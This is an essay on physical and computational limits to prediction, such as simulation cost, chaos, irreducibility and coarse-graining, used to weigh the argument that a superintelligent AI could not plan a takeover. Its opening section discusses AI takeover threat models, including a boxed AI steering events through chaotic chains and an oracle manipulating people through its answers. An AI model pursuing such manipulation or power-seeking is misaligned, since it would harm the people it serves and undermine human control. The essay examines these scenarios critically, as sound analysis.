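# Limits on predicting the future: computing cost, chaos, and forecasts that change what they forecast

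## The argument and the ideas it uses

Scientists and mathematicians have found several limits on how well anyone can predict the future. Some come from the size of the computer that a detailed simulation would need, some come from the way small measurement errors grow, and some arise because forecasters are part of the world and people react to their forecasts. Since at least 2010, writers have applied these limits to the debate about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Many people fear that such a system would take control away from humanity. These writers reply that no system could predict far enough ahead to do so.

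The fear has a short outline. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets it out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future). Superhuman AI systems would gradually gather power and resources, and would do so more easily than people because they are far more intelligent. The argument from prediction attacks the step from intelligence to power. Written out in full, it runs:

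1. To gain power over people, an AI system has to plan.
2. To plan, it has to predict accurately what its actions will lead to.
3. Accurate prediction of the world is impossible, because (a) the computation would cost too much, (b) nobody can measure the present precisely enough, and (c) the predictor's own presence and announcements change the events that it predicts.

Therefore a superintelligent AI is less dangerous than people fear.

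Published versions differ in which of the three grounds they use, and differ a good deal more in how much they conclude.

### From Laplace to the AI debate

The argument is against an idea of perfect foresight that the French mathematician Pierre Simon Laplace described in 1814 in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and that could analyze all these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers call it Laplace's demon.

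Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, split the demon's power into three abilities. It computes with unlimited speed, knows the true laws of motion, and measures the starting state without error. Ground (a) denies the first ability and ground (b) the third. The usual argument leaves out the second, which is odd, since slightly wrong laws can lead to badly wrong forecasts. Ground (c) has no counterpart among the three, because Laplace's demon stands outside the world and tells nobody its forecasts, so they can't change what happens.

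The computer scientist Mauro Vallati gives the argument in its boldest form in The Conversation, and then gives a case against it. Solving a problem, he writes, means understanding present conditions, predicting how they will develop and anticipating the results of one's actions. But according to quantum theory, nature is random at small scales. A physicist can estimate how long a certain amount of a radioactive element will take to decay, but not when any single atom will decay. On this view, a growing intelligence would reach a point where its predictions stopped improving, and it would then stop growing too. As a practical example, he says an AI system could not outsmart people by planning around extremely accurate long-range weather forecasts, because it could not get them.

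Vallati also considers the opposing view that the apparent randomness may reflect our own ignorance. Einstein thought quantum theory was incomplete and suspected that it left out hidden variables. A sufficiently advanced intelligence might discover them and be able to predict the world after all. Vallati's conclusion is cautious. He also remarks that AI was mostly narrow at the time, good at one job such as chess. That remark is now dated, but the argument from physics doesn't depend on it.

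I doubt that determinism matters as much here as both halves of the article suppose.

Discovering the hidden variables would not be enough, because the machine would still have to measure them, and approximate measurements can make forecasts fail even in a deterministic world. Randomness also need not prevent prediction. In his own example, the atom's decay is unpredictable, but the decay of a gram of the element follows a reliable curve.

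Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, make a weaker claim and support it better. Writing for AI Impacts, they take superintelligence in the strongest sense, as a mind whose computing power and memory are limited only by the laws of physics. They argue that even this mind would be tightly limited in some skills, because some systems are chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. A machine can fail to outdo people either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that no intelligence could do it well. Heninger and Johnson think that predicting some aspects of human behaviour is one of these hard tasks, which would make people harder to manipulate. They do not conclude that superintelligence would be harmless. They grant that many tasks leave much room for improvement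 on human skill, and that a superintelligence might beat people at predicting the statistics of chaotic motion even where it could not predict the motion itself.

The argument works best against one kind of story. In it, an AI system confined to a box says something that slightly changes the tone of voice its listener uses with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending in factories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls such plans impossible because some part of the chain will interact with a chaotic system. It also concedes that few people's worries depend on that story.

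A more moderate version of the argument is that extra intelligence gives less and less advantage as the planning horizon lengthens. Barak and Edelman make this case in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They accept that AI systems may come to surpass people in many technical fields, but they expect an AI engineer to be worth far more than an AI chief executive. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala finds a similar idea in essays by Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016), who argue that past some point, a planner in an unpredictable environment needs exponentially more resources to evaluate the growing number of possibilities. Sotala accepts that these limits are real but answers that their existence doesn't show that humans are anywhere near them.

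*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives a more direct answer, which is that the simple version of the argument works just as well with "humans" in place of "superintelligence". The argument would then be that chaos is common, plans need prediction, and chaotic systems cannot be predicted, so humans cannot plan well enough to achieve much. Humans plainly do achieve much, so a defender must also claim that people have already found most of the predictable structure in the world, which no theorem about chaos establishes.

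### Exact prediction and probability forecasts

The argument is persuasive largely because "accurate" can refer to two kinds of prediction. An exact prediction describes the full future state of a system, while a probability forecast gives a number for how likely a particular event is.

Nobody can predict where a particular nitrogen molecule now over Paris will be at noon tomorrow, because it collides with other molecules billions of times a second, and a tiny error about one collision changes the prediction of the next. But a meteorologist can give a 70% chance of rain in Paris tomorrow without knowing where any molecule is. Rain depends on bulk quantities such as humidity, temperature, pressure and wind, and an enormous number of molecular arrangements share the same values of these. Replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables in this way is called coarse-graining.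 A proof that nobody can predict the molecule's position therefore doesn't show that nobody can forecast rain.

Laplace himself wrote that the path of a molecule of air is as fixed as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference lies in our ignorance. People tend to forget that he then built a theory for forecasters who lack the demon's knowledge. If one of three urns holds only black balls and the other two hold only white, the chance of drawing black from the third urn is one third. Someone who learns that the first urn is white should raise it to one half. Each number is the right answer given the information available.

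But probability forecasts also have limits. Heninger and Johnson say that detailed weather simulations are useful for about ten days, after which historical climate data give better forecasts. This limit is the forecast horizon, the time beyond which a forecast of a given quantity is no better than a simple baseline such as the historical average.

Wrong laws can also make a forecast misleading well before that. Frigg and colleagues simulated a fish population with two equations, one treated as true and the other slightly wrong. Their one-step results never differed by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both forecasts started from the same 1,024 possible states. They overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but had almost nothing in common after eight. The forecast from the wrong equation gave high probability to things that did not happen. Chaos alone did not cause this failure,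 because the forecast from the true equation stayed informative throughout. Other philosophers dispute how far this example generalises.

The conclusion follows only if "accurate" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If it means exact, premise 3 is very plausible, but premise 2 is false, since generals and shopkeepers plan without exact predictions. If it means good enough to choose better actions than one's rivals, premise 2 is believable, but premise 3 needs a different kind of evidence.

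### How to score a forecast

A 70% forecast of rain allows for either outcome, so one day's weather cannot refute it, but a large set of such forecasts is quite easy to check. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on half the days in some town. A forecaster who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another says "80%" on half the mornings and "20%" on the rest, and it rains on 80% of the first group of days and 20% of the second. She is also calibrated, but her forecasts show which days are more likely to be wet.

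A scoring rule turns both qualities into one number. The quadratic score for an event with two possible outcomes is twice the probability given to what happened, minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If p is the forecast probability of rain, then

- score if it rains = 2p − [p² + (1 − p)²]
- score if it stays dry = 2(1 − p) − [p² + (1 − p)²]

For a 70% forecast of rain, the squares add up to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The forecast scores 1.40 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02 if the day is dry. In the town above, the forecaster who always says "50%" scores 0.50 every day, while the better-informed one averages 0.68.

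The rule also rewards honesty. Let q be the forecaster's real belief and p the number she announces. Her expected score is highest when p = q, and any other announcement costs her 2(p − q)² on average. For someone who really believes that the chance of rain is 70%, the possible announcements compare as follows:

| Announced chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
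| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some natural-looking rules lack it. If the score were the probability given to what happened, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.58 for saying "70%" and 0.70 for saying "100%", and so would do best to exaggerate.

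The guarantee holds only if announcing the forecast does not affect the outcome. A rain forecast meets this condition, but a forecast that a bank will fail may not, because depositors who read it may withdraw their money.

### Predictors, oracles and agents

A predictor is any system, human or machine, that outputs statements or probabilities about future events. In the AI literature, an oracle is an AI system built only to answer questions. An agent chooses actions to bring something about.

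The distinction between oracles and agents is not always clear. In the LessWrong comments on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader objected that even an oracle can act, by choosing answers that lead people to further its intentions. Another replied that such a system is an agent that works through its answers, whatever its builders meant to make. The second reader also made a point relevant to premise 2, that the owner of a trustworthy oracle would ask it for plans that do not rely on predicting the unpredictable, rather than ask for such predictions.

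Oracles and agents are both embedded predictors, meaning that they are part of the world they predict. The facts to be predicted therefore include their own memory, running time and outputs. Running time matters even in the simplest case, since a forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes two days to compute. Outputs matter when people's responses to them can change the outcome. Announcing an eclipse does not affect whether it happens, but announcing a bank failure may cause the failure, or may prompt a rescue that prevents it.

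Three premises remain to be tested: that gaining power over people requires planning, that planning requires accurate prediction, and that accurate prediction is impossible. The third is based on the amount of computing required, imprecise measurement, and the predictor's own effect on events. Each of these obstacles needs its own test, because a forecaster who overcomes one may still face another.

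## How large a computer an exact simulation would need

The amount of computing required is the easiest to quantify of the three grounds for calling accurate prediction impossible. A litre of air is enough for a first example.

### One litre of air

At room temperature and normal pressure, a litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Suppose a computer treats them as tiny billiard balls. It needs six numbers for each one, three for position and three for velocity. Suppose also that it keeps each number to 32 binary digits. For position, that divides the ten-centimetre edge of a cubic litre into about four billion steps, each about a sixteenth as wide as a nitrogen molecule. The record of a single instant then takes

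2.5 × 10²² molecules × 6 numbers × 32 bits ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ bits

or 600 zettabytes. A zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes, which would fill a billion one-terabyte drives.

The market research firm IDC estimated that the world's storage devices could hold 7.9 zettabytes in 2021 (*Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*). In 2019 it had forecast a capacity of 11.7 zettabytes for 2023 (*Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023*). Simulating the litre of air exactly would take 76 times the 2021 capacity. Even if capacity has quadrupled since then, it would take 19 times what exists now.

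This count is somewhat too high. Molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, so the computer doesn't need to record which is which, and quantum theory doesn't allow a molecule to have both a position and a velocity precise to 32 digits. Entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a material could be in, gives a smaller count. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) gives the number of bits as S / (k ln 2), where S is the entropy and k is Boltzmann's constant. A litre of air has an entropy of about 8.3 joules per kelvin, which converts to roughly 9 × 10²³ bits, or a little over 100 zettabytes, still about fourteen times the 2021 total.

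This covers only the starting position. Each molecule collides about seven billion times a second, so simulating the litre for one second means computing about 9 × 10³¹ collisions.

### Why a quantum description is far larger

The entropy count assumes that the gas is in one definite state out of a long list. Quantum theory also allows the gas to be in a combination of all these states. Describing such a combination requires an amplitude for every state, a complex number whose squared size is the probability of finding the gas in that state.

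The list of amplitudes grows exponentially with the number of particles. A particle with two states, "up" and "down", needs two amplitudes. Two such particles need four, because the possibilities are up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down. Ten need 1,024, and 300 need 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Lloyd (2002) estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the observable universe could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. A conventional computer made of all that matter could not store even one bit per amplitude for 300 particles, let alone for 10²² molecules.

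This is the worst case. If the 300 particles have never interacted, each needs only its own two amplitudes, and the list has 600 entries. Even if they have interacted, a quantum computer doesn't need the list, because it represents the 300 two-state particles with 300 two-state particles of its own. Lloyd notes that such a machine needs only as many degrees of freedom as the system it simulates, and a number of steps proportional to the time simulated. The exponential growth in computing resources therefore comes from using a conventional computer, not from simulation itself. However, the user can't read out the amplitudes, because measuring the quantum computer gives just one possible outcome, drawn with the right probability.

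### The physical ceilings

To judge what a superintelligence could build, we need to use limits set by physics, not today's storage capacity, which better engineering can raise.

In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass, including its power supply. A computer of mass m can use at most mc² of energy to represent information. Bremermann took the uncertainty principle to set the smallest energy difference that anyone can detect in a given time, and he divided mc² by Planck's constant to get the number of distinguishable signals per second. On this estimate, a computer the size of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, would process about 10⁹³ bits. *Transcomputational Problems*, a blog essay on the limit, credits him with the term "transcomputational"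 for problems that need more than this. For example, a grid of 100 by 100 black or white squares has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many for any computer to check. Bremermann concluded that such problems call for ingenuity rather than faster computers.

Bremermann's derivation is flawed because, as Lloyd explains, measuring an energy precisely does not require a minimum time. A system does need a minimum time to change from one state to another that is distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds for such a change, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. For one kilogram of matter, with E = mc², the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Bremermann's figure of 2 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second is within a factor of three of this.

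Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would reach the limit only if all of its mass were converted to energy and all of that energy were used for logic operations. In a volume of one litre, it could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits as radiation at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with only one error in every ten billion operations, correcting the errors would produce 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat, about the power output of the Sun. A later analysis, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, puts the limit a thousand times lower for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing.

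Lloyd also gives a figure for ordinary cold matter, which is more useful here. If every atomic nucleus in a kilogram stores one bit, the kilogram holds about 10²⁵ bits and could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. This computer would not have to explode to run, but nobody knows how to build it either.

Rolf Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) that a computer must give off heat of the order of kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, whenever it performs a step that cannot be undone. Erasing a bit is such a step, because afterwards nobody can tell whether it was a 0 or a 1. The minimum heat is kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The litre of air has so many collisions that, even at this minimum, a computer that simulated it in real time and overwrote the velocities of two molecules at each collision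 would give off nearly 50 trillion watts, compared with around 20 trillion for humanity's total energy use.

However, the limit applies only to steps that destroy information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, and so without this minimum energy use. Landauer accepted this, and wrote in *Information is physical* (1991) that there is no unavoidable minimum energy per step. Real computers are far from this ideal, and even an ideal one would have to get rid of its errors, which takes energy.

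These limits would still allow a simulation of the litre of air. At one bit per nucleus, a record of its molecules as billiard balls would fit into half a kilogram of matter, and a computer performing 10⁴⁰ operations per second would have about a hundred million operations for each collision. But the computer would weigh about 400 times as much as the air. The same ratio holds for larger volumes, so a record of the whole atmosphere would need about 2 × 10²¹ kilograms of memory, a few per cent of the mass of the Moon. This estimate leaves out the oceans and people, and it ignores quantum theory.

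Lloyd calculates that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. He multiplies the energy of its matter by its age and divides by ħ, assuming the standard Big Bang model and ignoring small numerical factors. Including gravity raises the storage limit from 10⁹⁰ to about 10¹²⁰ bits, but this figure is provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity. The amount of computing any observer can still do in the future is also finite, because the universe's expansion is accelerating, and *Universal Limits on Computation* puts it at a figure comparable to Lloyd's.

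| What is stored, or could be | Bits |
|---|---|
| All the world's storage devices, 2021 | 6 × 10²² |
| One litre of air, counted by entropy | 9 × 10²³ |
| One litre of air, six 32-bit numbers per molecule | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Capacity of 1 kg of ordinary matter | 10²⁵ |
| Capacity of 1 kg at Lloyd's limit | 2 × 10³¹ |
| The Earth's atmosphere, six 32-bit numbers per molecule | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Capacity of all matter in the observable universe | 10⁹⁰ |
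| 300 two-state particles, one bit per amplitude | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

Lloyd points out that his totals are both the most that any computer could have done with all the matter in the universe and the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe directly. The smallest computer that could run this simulation is therefore as large as the universe.

### A memory inside the system it records

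Lloyd's totals depend on physics that may change. A simpler argument needs only counting, and it applies to any embedded predictor.

A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states. If it is in a room with one lamp, which is either on or off, the memory and lamp together have 2 × 2ⁿ possible states, twice as many as the memory can record separately. If the surroundings have k bits, the combined system has 2ᵏ times as many states as the memory can record. Each state of the memory can correctly describe at most one of the 2ᵏ states of the surroundings, and is wrong for the rest.

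The argument applies only to a record that must be able to describe every possible state. A small memory could still describe a very regular world, just as one sentence can describe a chessboard with a million squares. The argument also doesn't rule out a record that omits detail or one that describes an earlier moment.

People often describe the difficulty as an infinite regress. If a computer simulates the world that contains it, the simulated world contains a computer running its own simulation, and so on forever. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) rejects full-scale simulation of the world from inside it for this reason. It argues that leaving the computer out would not help, because the intelligent species in the simulation would presumably want to simulate their universe too.

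### How a program can contain its own description

The regress is less serious than it looks. Consider this instruction:

> Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Applying the instruction to the words in quotation marks produces the original line. The line contains everything needed to reproduce itself without containing an endless series of smaller lines. The quoted words are used twice, once as text to copy and once as text to quote.

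Programmers can use the same trick. In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version, now known as his second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure f that accepts a program and some data x, there is a program e whose output on x is f(e, x). In other words, e applies f to its own text. For example, if f counts the characters in a program, e prints its own length.

This doesn't contradict the counting argument, because the program describes only one text, its own, whereas the memory in the room had to be able to hold a different record for every state the room might be in.

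### A computer that simulates its own universe

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute has applied Kleene's theorem to whole universes to study the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our universe is a program running on someone's computer. He says in Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026) that the debate about this hypothesis "lacked basic mathematical scaffolding". He set out some of the missing mathematics in a preprint, *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024), and a journal article, *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2025).

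Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its surroundings. He assumes that an ordinary program could calculate how this universe changes, and that the computer inside it can run any program. Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the entire universe at time t, if the surroundings start in state w and the computer starts with program n. Since g is computable, Kleene's theorem applies to it. For any time t, there is a program n* such that, for every starting state w,

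output of n* on input w = g(t, w, n*)

The right-hand side describes the whole universe at time t, including the computer running n*. So despite the regress, the computer eventually stops with a complete and correct description of its universe at that time.

The computer always stops after time t, too late for its answer to be a forecast. Wolpert proves this by contradiction. If the computer had finished by time t, its memory at time t would hold the finished answer. That answer describes the whole universe at time t, including both the contents of the memory and the state of its surroundings. The memory would therefore have to contain a description longer than itself, which is impossible. This is the same counting problem as before, and the computer avoids it only by describing a moment that has passed.

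One of Wolpert's examples shows how little foresight this involves. A laptop copies the exact state of its surroundings in the morning. Nobody touches it after that, and it only counts the seconds until noon, so its own state at noon is easy to describe. In the afternoon it uses the morning's data to calculate the state of the surroundings at noon, then adds the description of itself. By evening it has an exact description of the universe at noon. Wolpert concedes that one might call this a mild form of cheating. He gives another procedure that computes the surroundings continually, producing one full state after another, but it still finishes each description after the moment described.

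The result also assumes that the computer's memory can grow as needed, that its surroundings follow deterministic rules, and that it receives their exact starting state. Wolpert's "universe" may be a coarse-grained part of a real one. He claims only that self-simulation is logically possible, not that our universe meets these conditions. If Lloyd is right about the limits on storage, a computer's memory can't grow indefinitely in our universe.

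A computer inside the world therefore cannot simulate the world exactly in time to be useful. But Wolpert's proof of the delay depends on the computer having to describe its own memory along with everything else. The proof does not apply to a computer that predicts only some facts about its surroundings, such as the date of an eclipse or the chance of rain in Paris, and it does not show how much computing a useful forecast of that kind needs.

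## When a forecast can be cheaper than the process

A total eclipse of the Sun crossed Iceland and Spain on 12 August 2026, and another will cross Canada on 23 August 2044. The Sun, Moon and Earth return to nearly the same arrangement after 223 lunar months, or 6,585 days and about eight hours. An astronomer can therefore find the second date by adding that interval to the first, without tracking the Moon through the eighteen years between.

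Other processes seem to have no such shortcut, and the argument against AI planning is strongest if most processes in the world also lack one. The standard example is small enough to draw on a sheet of squared paper.

### Running a process by hand

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together, step by step, according to one fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the grid is a single row, each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

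Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states Rule 110 in a sentence. A 0 becomes a 1 if its right-hand neighbour is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s. Every other cell stays as it is. Starting from a single 1 with 0s all around it, the row develops like this:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 |
| 1 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
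| 5 | 00110001 |
| 6 | 01110011 |
| 7 | 11010111 |

Between steps 2 and 3, for example, the middle of the three 1s turns to 0 because it has a 1 on each side. The 0 to the left of the group turns to 1 because it has a 1 on its right.

Under Rule 254, a cell becomes 1 if it or either neighbour is 1. A single 1 therefore grows into a solid block that is 2t + 1 cells long after t steps. This formula gives 2,000,001 ones after a million steps, without computing the rows in between. For Rule 110, nobody has a formula that works for every starting row and gives the row a million steps later.

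The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting it always takes almost as many steps of computation as the process itself. Even a forecaster who knows the rule and the starting state exactly must do this computation, whereas chaos limits forecasts because the starting state isn't known precisely enough.

It's hard to tell by looking whether a process is irreducible. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) describes Langton's ant, an imaginary insect on a grid of black and white squares. The ant turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. Its path looks random for about 10,000 steps. Then it starts to repeat a 104-step pattern that carries it away in a straight line forever, which makes its path easy to predict. No one has proved that the ant must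 do this, and people know that it does only because they ran it.

### Proofs and conjectures

The phrase "almost as many steps" in Wolfram's definition could mean several things. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) gave a more precise definition in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. They call a process irreducible if every program that computes its nth state must also compute, for each earlier state, a value from which a short calculation recovers that state. They proved that no program can compute the nth state of such a process faster than the fastest program that lists every state in order. But Zwirn adds that nobody has yet shown that Rule 110 or Langton's ant meets this definition.

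Mathematicians have proved something a little weaker about Rule 110. Cook showed that it can imitate any computer program if the program is suitably coded into the starting row. Neary and Woods (2006) then showed in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that it does so efficiently, so predicting it is among the hardest problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

To find one cell's value after a million steps, a single processor running the rule has to fill in about a trillion cells. With enough processors working in parallel, this takes a million rounds, as *Life Without Death is P-complete* explains for automata in general. A large shortcut would cut the number of rounds to roughly a power of the logarithm of a million, perhaps a few hundred. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, point out that if Rule 110 had such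 a shortcut, so would every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists think some of these problems have no such shortcut, though no one has proved it. Even if they are right, the result covers only the worst case, so there could still be shortcuts for particular starting rows or smaller savings for all of them.

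*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) describes a single particle bouncing between fixed mirrors. The infinitely many digits of its exact position serve as the memory of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Curved mirrors stretch or squeeze the particle's possible paths, which moves the digits one place left or right, and each trip through the mirrors carries out one step of a program. The particle enters a certain region only if the program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. So no general method can tell whether the particle will ever enter the region, even if its exact starting point is known.

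Moore contrasts this with a standard chaotic system, where a forecast t steps ahead needs about t digits of the starting position, but someone who has those digits can look up the answer. With the mirrors, even someone who has the digits can in general do no better than run the system and wait.

The theorem is less of a threat to planners than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it requires infinitely many digits. *'Next-Level' Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that only idealised systems with something infinite in them can be undecidable in this sense, because anyone could in principle list all the states of a finite system. Second, the theorem is about whether something will *ever* happen. A computer can determine whether the particle enters the region within its next thousand trips by following those trips. Plans have deadlines, so most of a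 planner's questions have a time limit too, and the difficulty is again the amount of computation needed to answer them.

Researchers disagree about how much the infinities matter. David Wolpert, who has worked on self-simulating universes, told Quanta Magazine that such results are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Moore thinks it is solipsistic to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite, and meteorologists do treat the ocean as an infinitely divisible fluid. But in his paper, Moore calls his systems "somewhat contrived" and only suggests that something as complex may occur in natural cases, such as three bodies moving under gravity.

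Later undecidability results are similar. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no single method can determine, for every possible material, whether lifting it out of its lowest energy state takes some minimum amount of energy. Physicists can still work this out for many particular materials.

Wolfram makes the much stronger claim that irreducible processes are common in nature, and that this is why scientists find complex systems so hard to model. This is a conjecture, which he derives from his Principle of Computational Equivalence. The principle holds that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. His evidence is largely many pictures of automata in which no shortcut is visible. He writes that one of them "appears to be" irreducible and, elsewhere in the same book, that many others "no doubt" are. But Langton's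 ant would also have shown no visible shortcut for its first 10,000 steps, and it then settles into a repeating pattern that is easy to predict.

### Asking about blocks instead of cells

Even if Wolfram is right, a forecaster might still predict the large-scale behaviour of an irreducible process, just as a meteorologist forecasts rain without tracking molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on all 256 elementary cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004).

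They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single symbol, which discards some information. They then looked for a simpler rule that acts on the symbols. The new rule works only if, for every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then replacing the blocks gives exactly the same row as replacing the blocks first and running the new rule for one step. If two rows with the same symbols ever develop into rows with different symbols, the attempt fails, and one has to try another block size or another way of assigning symbols.

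Rule 146 is an example. It sets a cell to 1 if the cell and its two neighbours are 001, 100 or 111, and to 0 otherwise, and it produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and replaced each block with one symbol, 1 if all three cells were 1 and 0 otherwise. These symbols follow Rule 128, which sets a cell to 1 only if the cell and both its neighbours were 1.

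Under Rule 146, a run of three or more 1s loses one cell at each end per step, and any new run of that length is what remains of a longer one. So a run of 101 ones will be down to three after 49 steps, whatever happens in the rest of the row. The apparent randomness is all in the single 1s and pairs, which the symbols leave out.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-grained version of 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 with their mirror images and colour reversals. They didn't know whether these 16 have no coarse-grained version or their computer was too small to find one.

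The figure of 240 somewhat overstates the method's success. Many of the new rules behaved no more simply than the old ones. Rule 146 looks random, but nobody has proved it irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld count only one of the 256 rules, Rule 110, as proven irreducible, in a looser sense than Zwirn's, and the predictable version they found of it is correct but trivial. Under Rule 110, the sequence 01010 can appear only in the starting row. If 1 stands for that sequence and 0 for every other block of five, the forecast is 0 everywhere after the starting row.

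Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a better example: an automaton with 14 symbols that can simulate every other automaton, so some questions about its future are undecidable. With blocks of two cells and a suitable choice of symbols, its coarse-grained version copies itself from one step to the next. That version represents three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything more complicated. However, the automaton's designers had left part of its rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld chose the missing part in a way that helped the coarse-graining.

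Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of lost detail. Some differences between starting rows die out after a few steps, so leaving them out has no long-term effect. Others spread through the cells without limit but never affect the symbols. The forecast for Rule 146 leaves out details of the second kind. If one cell in a mixed block changes, the original and altered histories can diverge indefinitely, but the forecast of the large runs stays exactly the same.

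So a forecaster can't freely choose what to predict, but has to pick from the coarse descriptions that the process allows. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, with 1s for cars and 0s for gaps. A coarse-grained version shows where the jams are and where the road is empty, but not which cell of a half-full block holds the car. That would be enough for a highway agency, but wouldn't help someone whose plan depends on one car being in one place at one moment.

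### Learning the shortcut from past weather

Finding a good coarse description can take far more computing than using it. There are 65,534 ways to sort the possible blocks of four cells into two kinds, and more than four billion ways for blocks of five. But someone only has to search once. Weather centres have recently done something similar on a much larger scale, using a lot of computing up front so that each later forecast needs less.

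A conventional weather forecast is already coarse-grained. The computer divides the atmosphere into boxes several kilometres wide and applies the equations for moving air, heat and moisture to each box, a few minutes of weather at a time. A learned model replaces these equations with a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers train on decades of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) built a network that takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. Training repeatedly compares the network's predictions with what happened and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. A ten-day forecast takes forty runs, with each prediction fed into the next run.

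ECMWF began using this system, the AIFS, for its regular forecasts in February 2025. In July 2025 it added a version that runs many slightly different forecasts to produce probabilities. It trained this version with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score for stating the true probabilities. ECMWF reported that the two versions did better than its physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20% on some, including the tracks of tropical cyclones and temperatures near the ground. It also reported that the learned system makes a forecast more than ten times as fast and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

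The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025. It took a model from Google DeepMind and trained it further on its own data. According to NOAA, a sixteen-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing its conventional model uses. NOAA's version for forecasting probabilities gives useful forecasts 18 to 24 hours further ahead than the conventional one. The first release was better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones over longer periods, but worse at predicting how strong they would become.

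So most of the computing in a physics simulation is unnecessary for the forecasts that people use most. Some of the reduction comes from using a coarser grid. ECMWF's learned models divide the globe into cells about 31 kilometres wide, against 9 for its main physics model, which therefore computes about twelve times as many columns of air. But a physics model on the coarser grid would normally be less accurate than the main model, while the learned one was more accurate.

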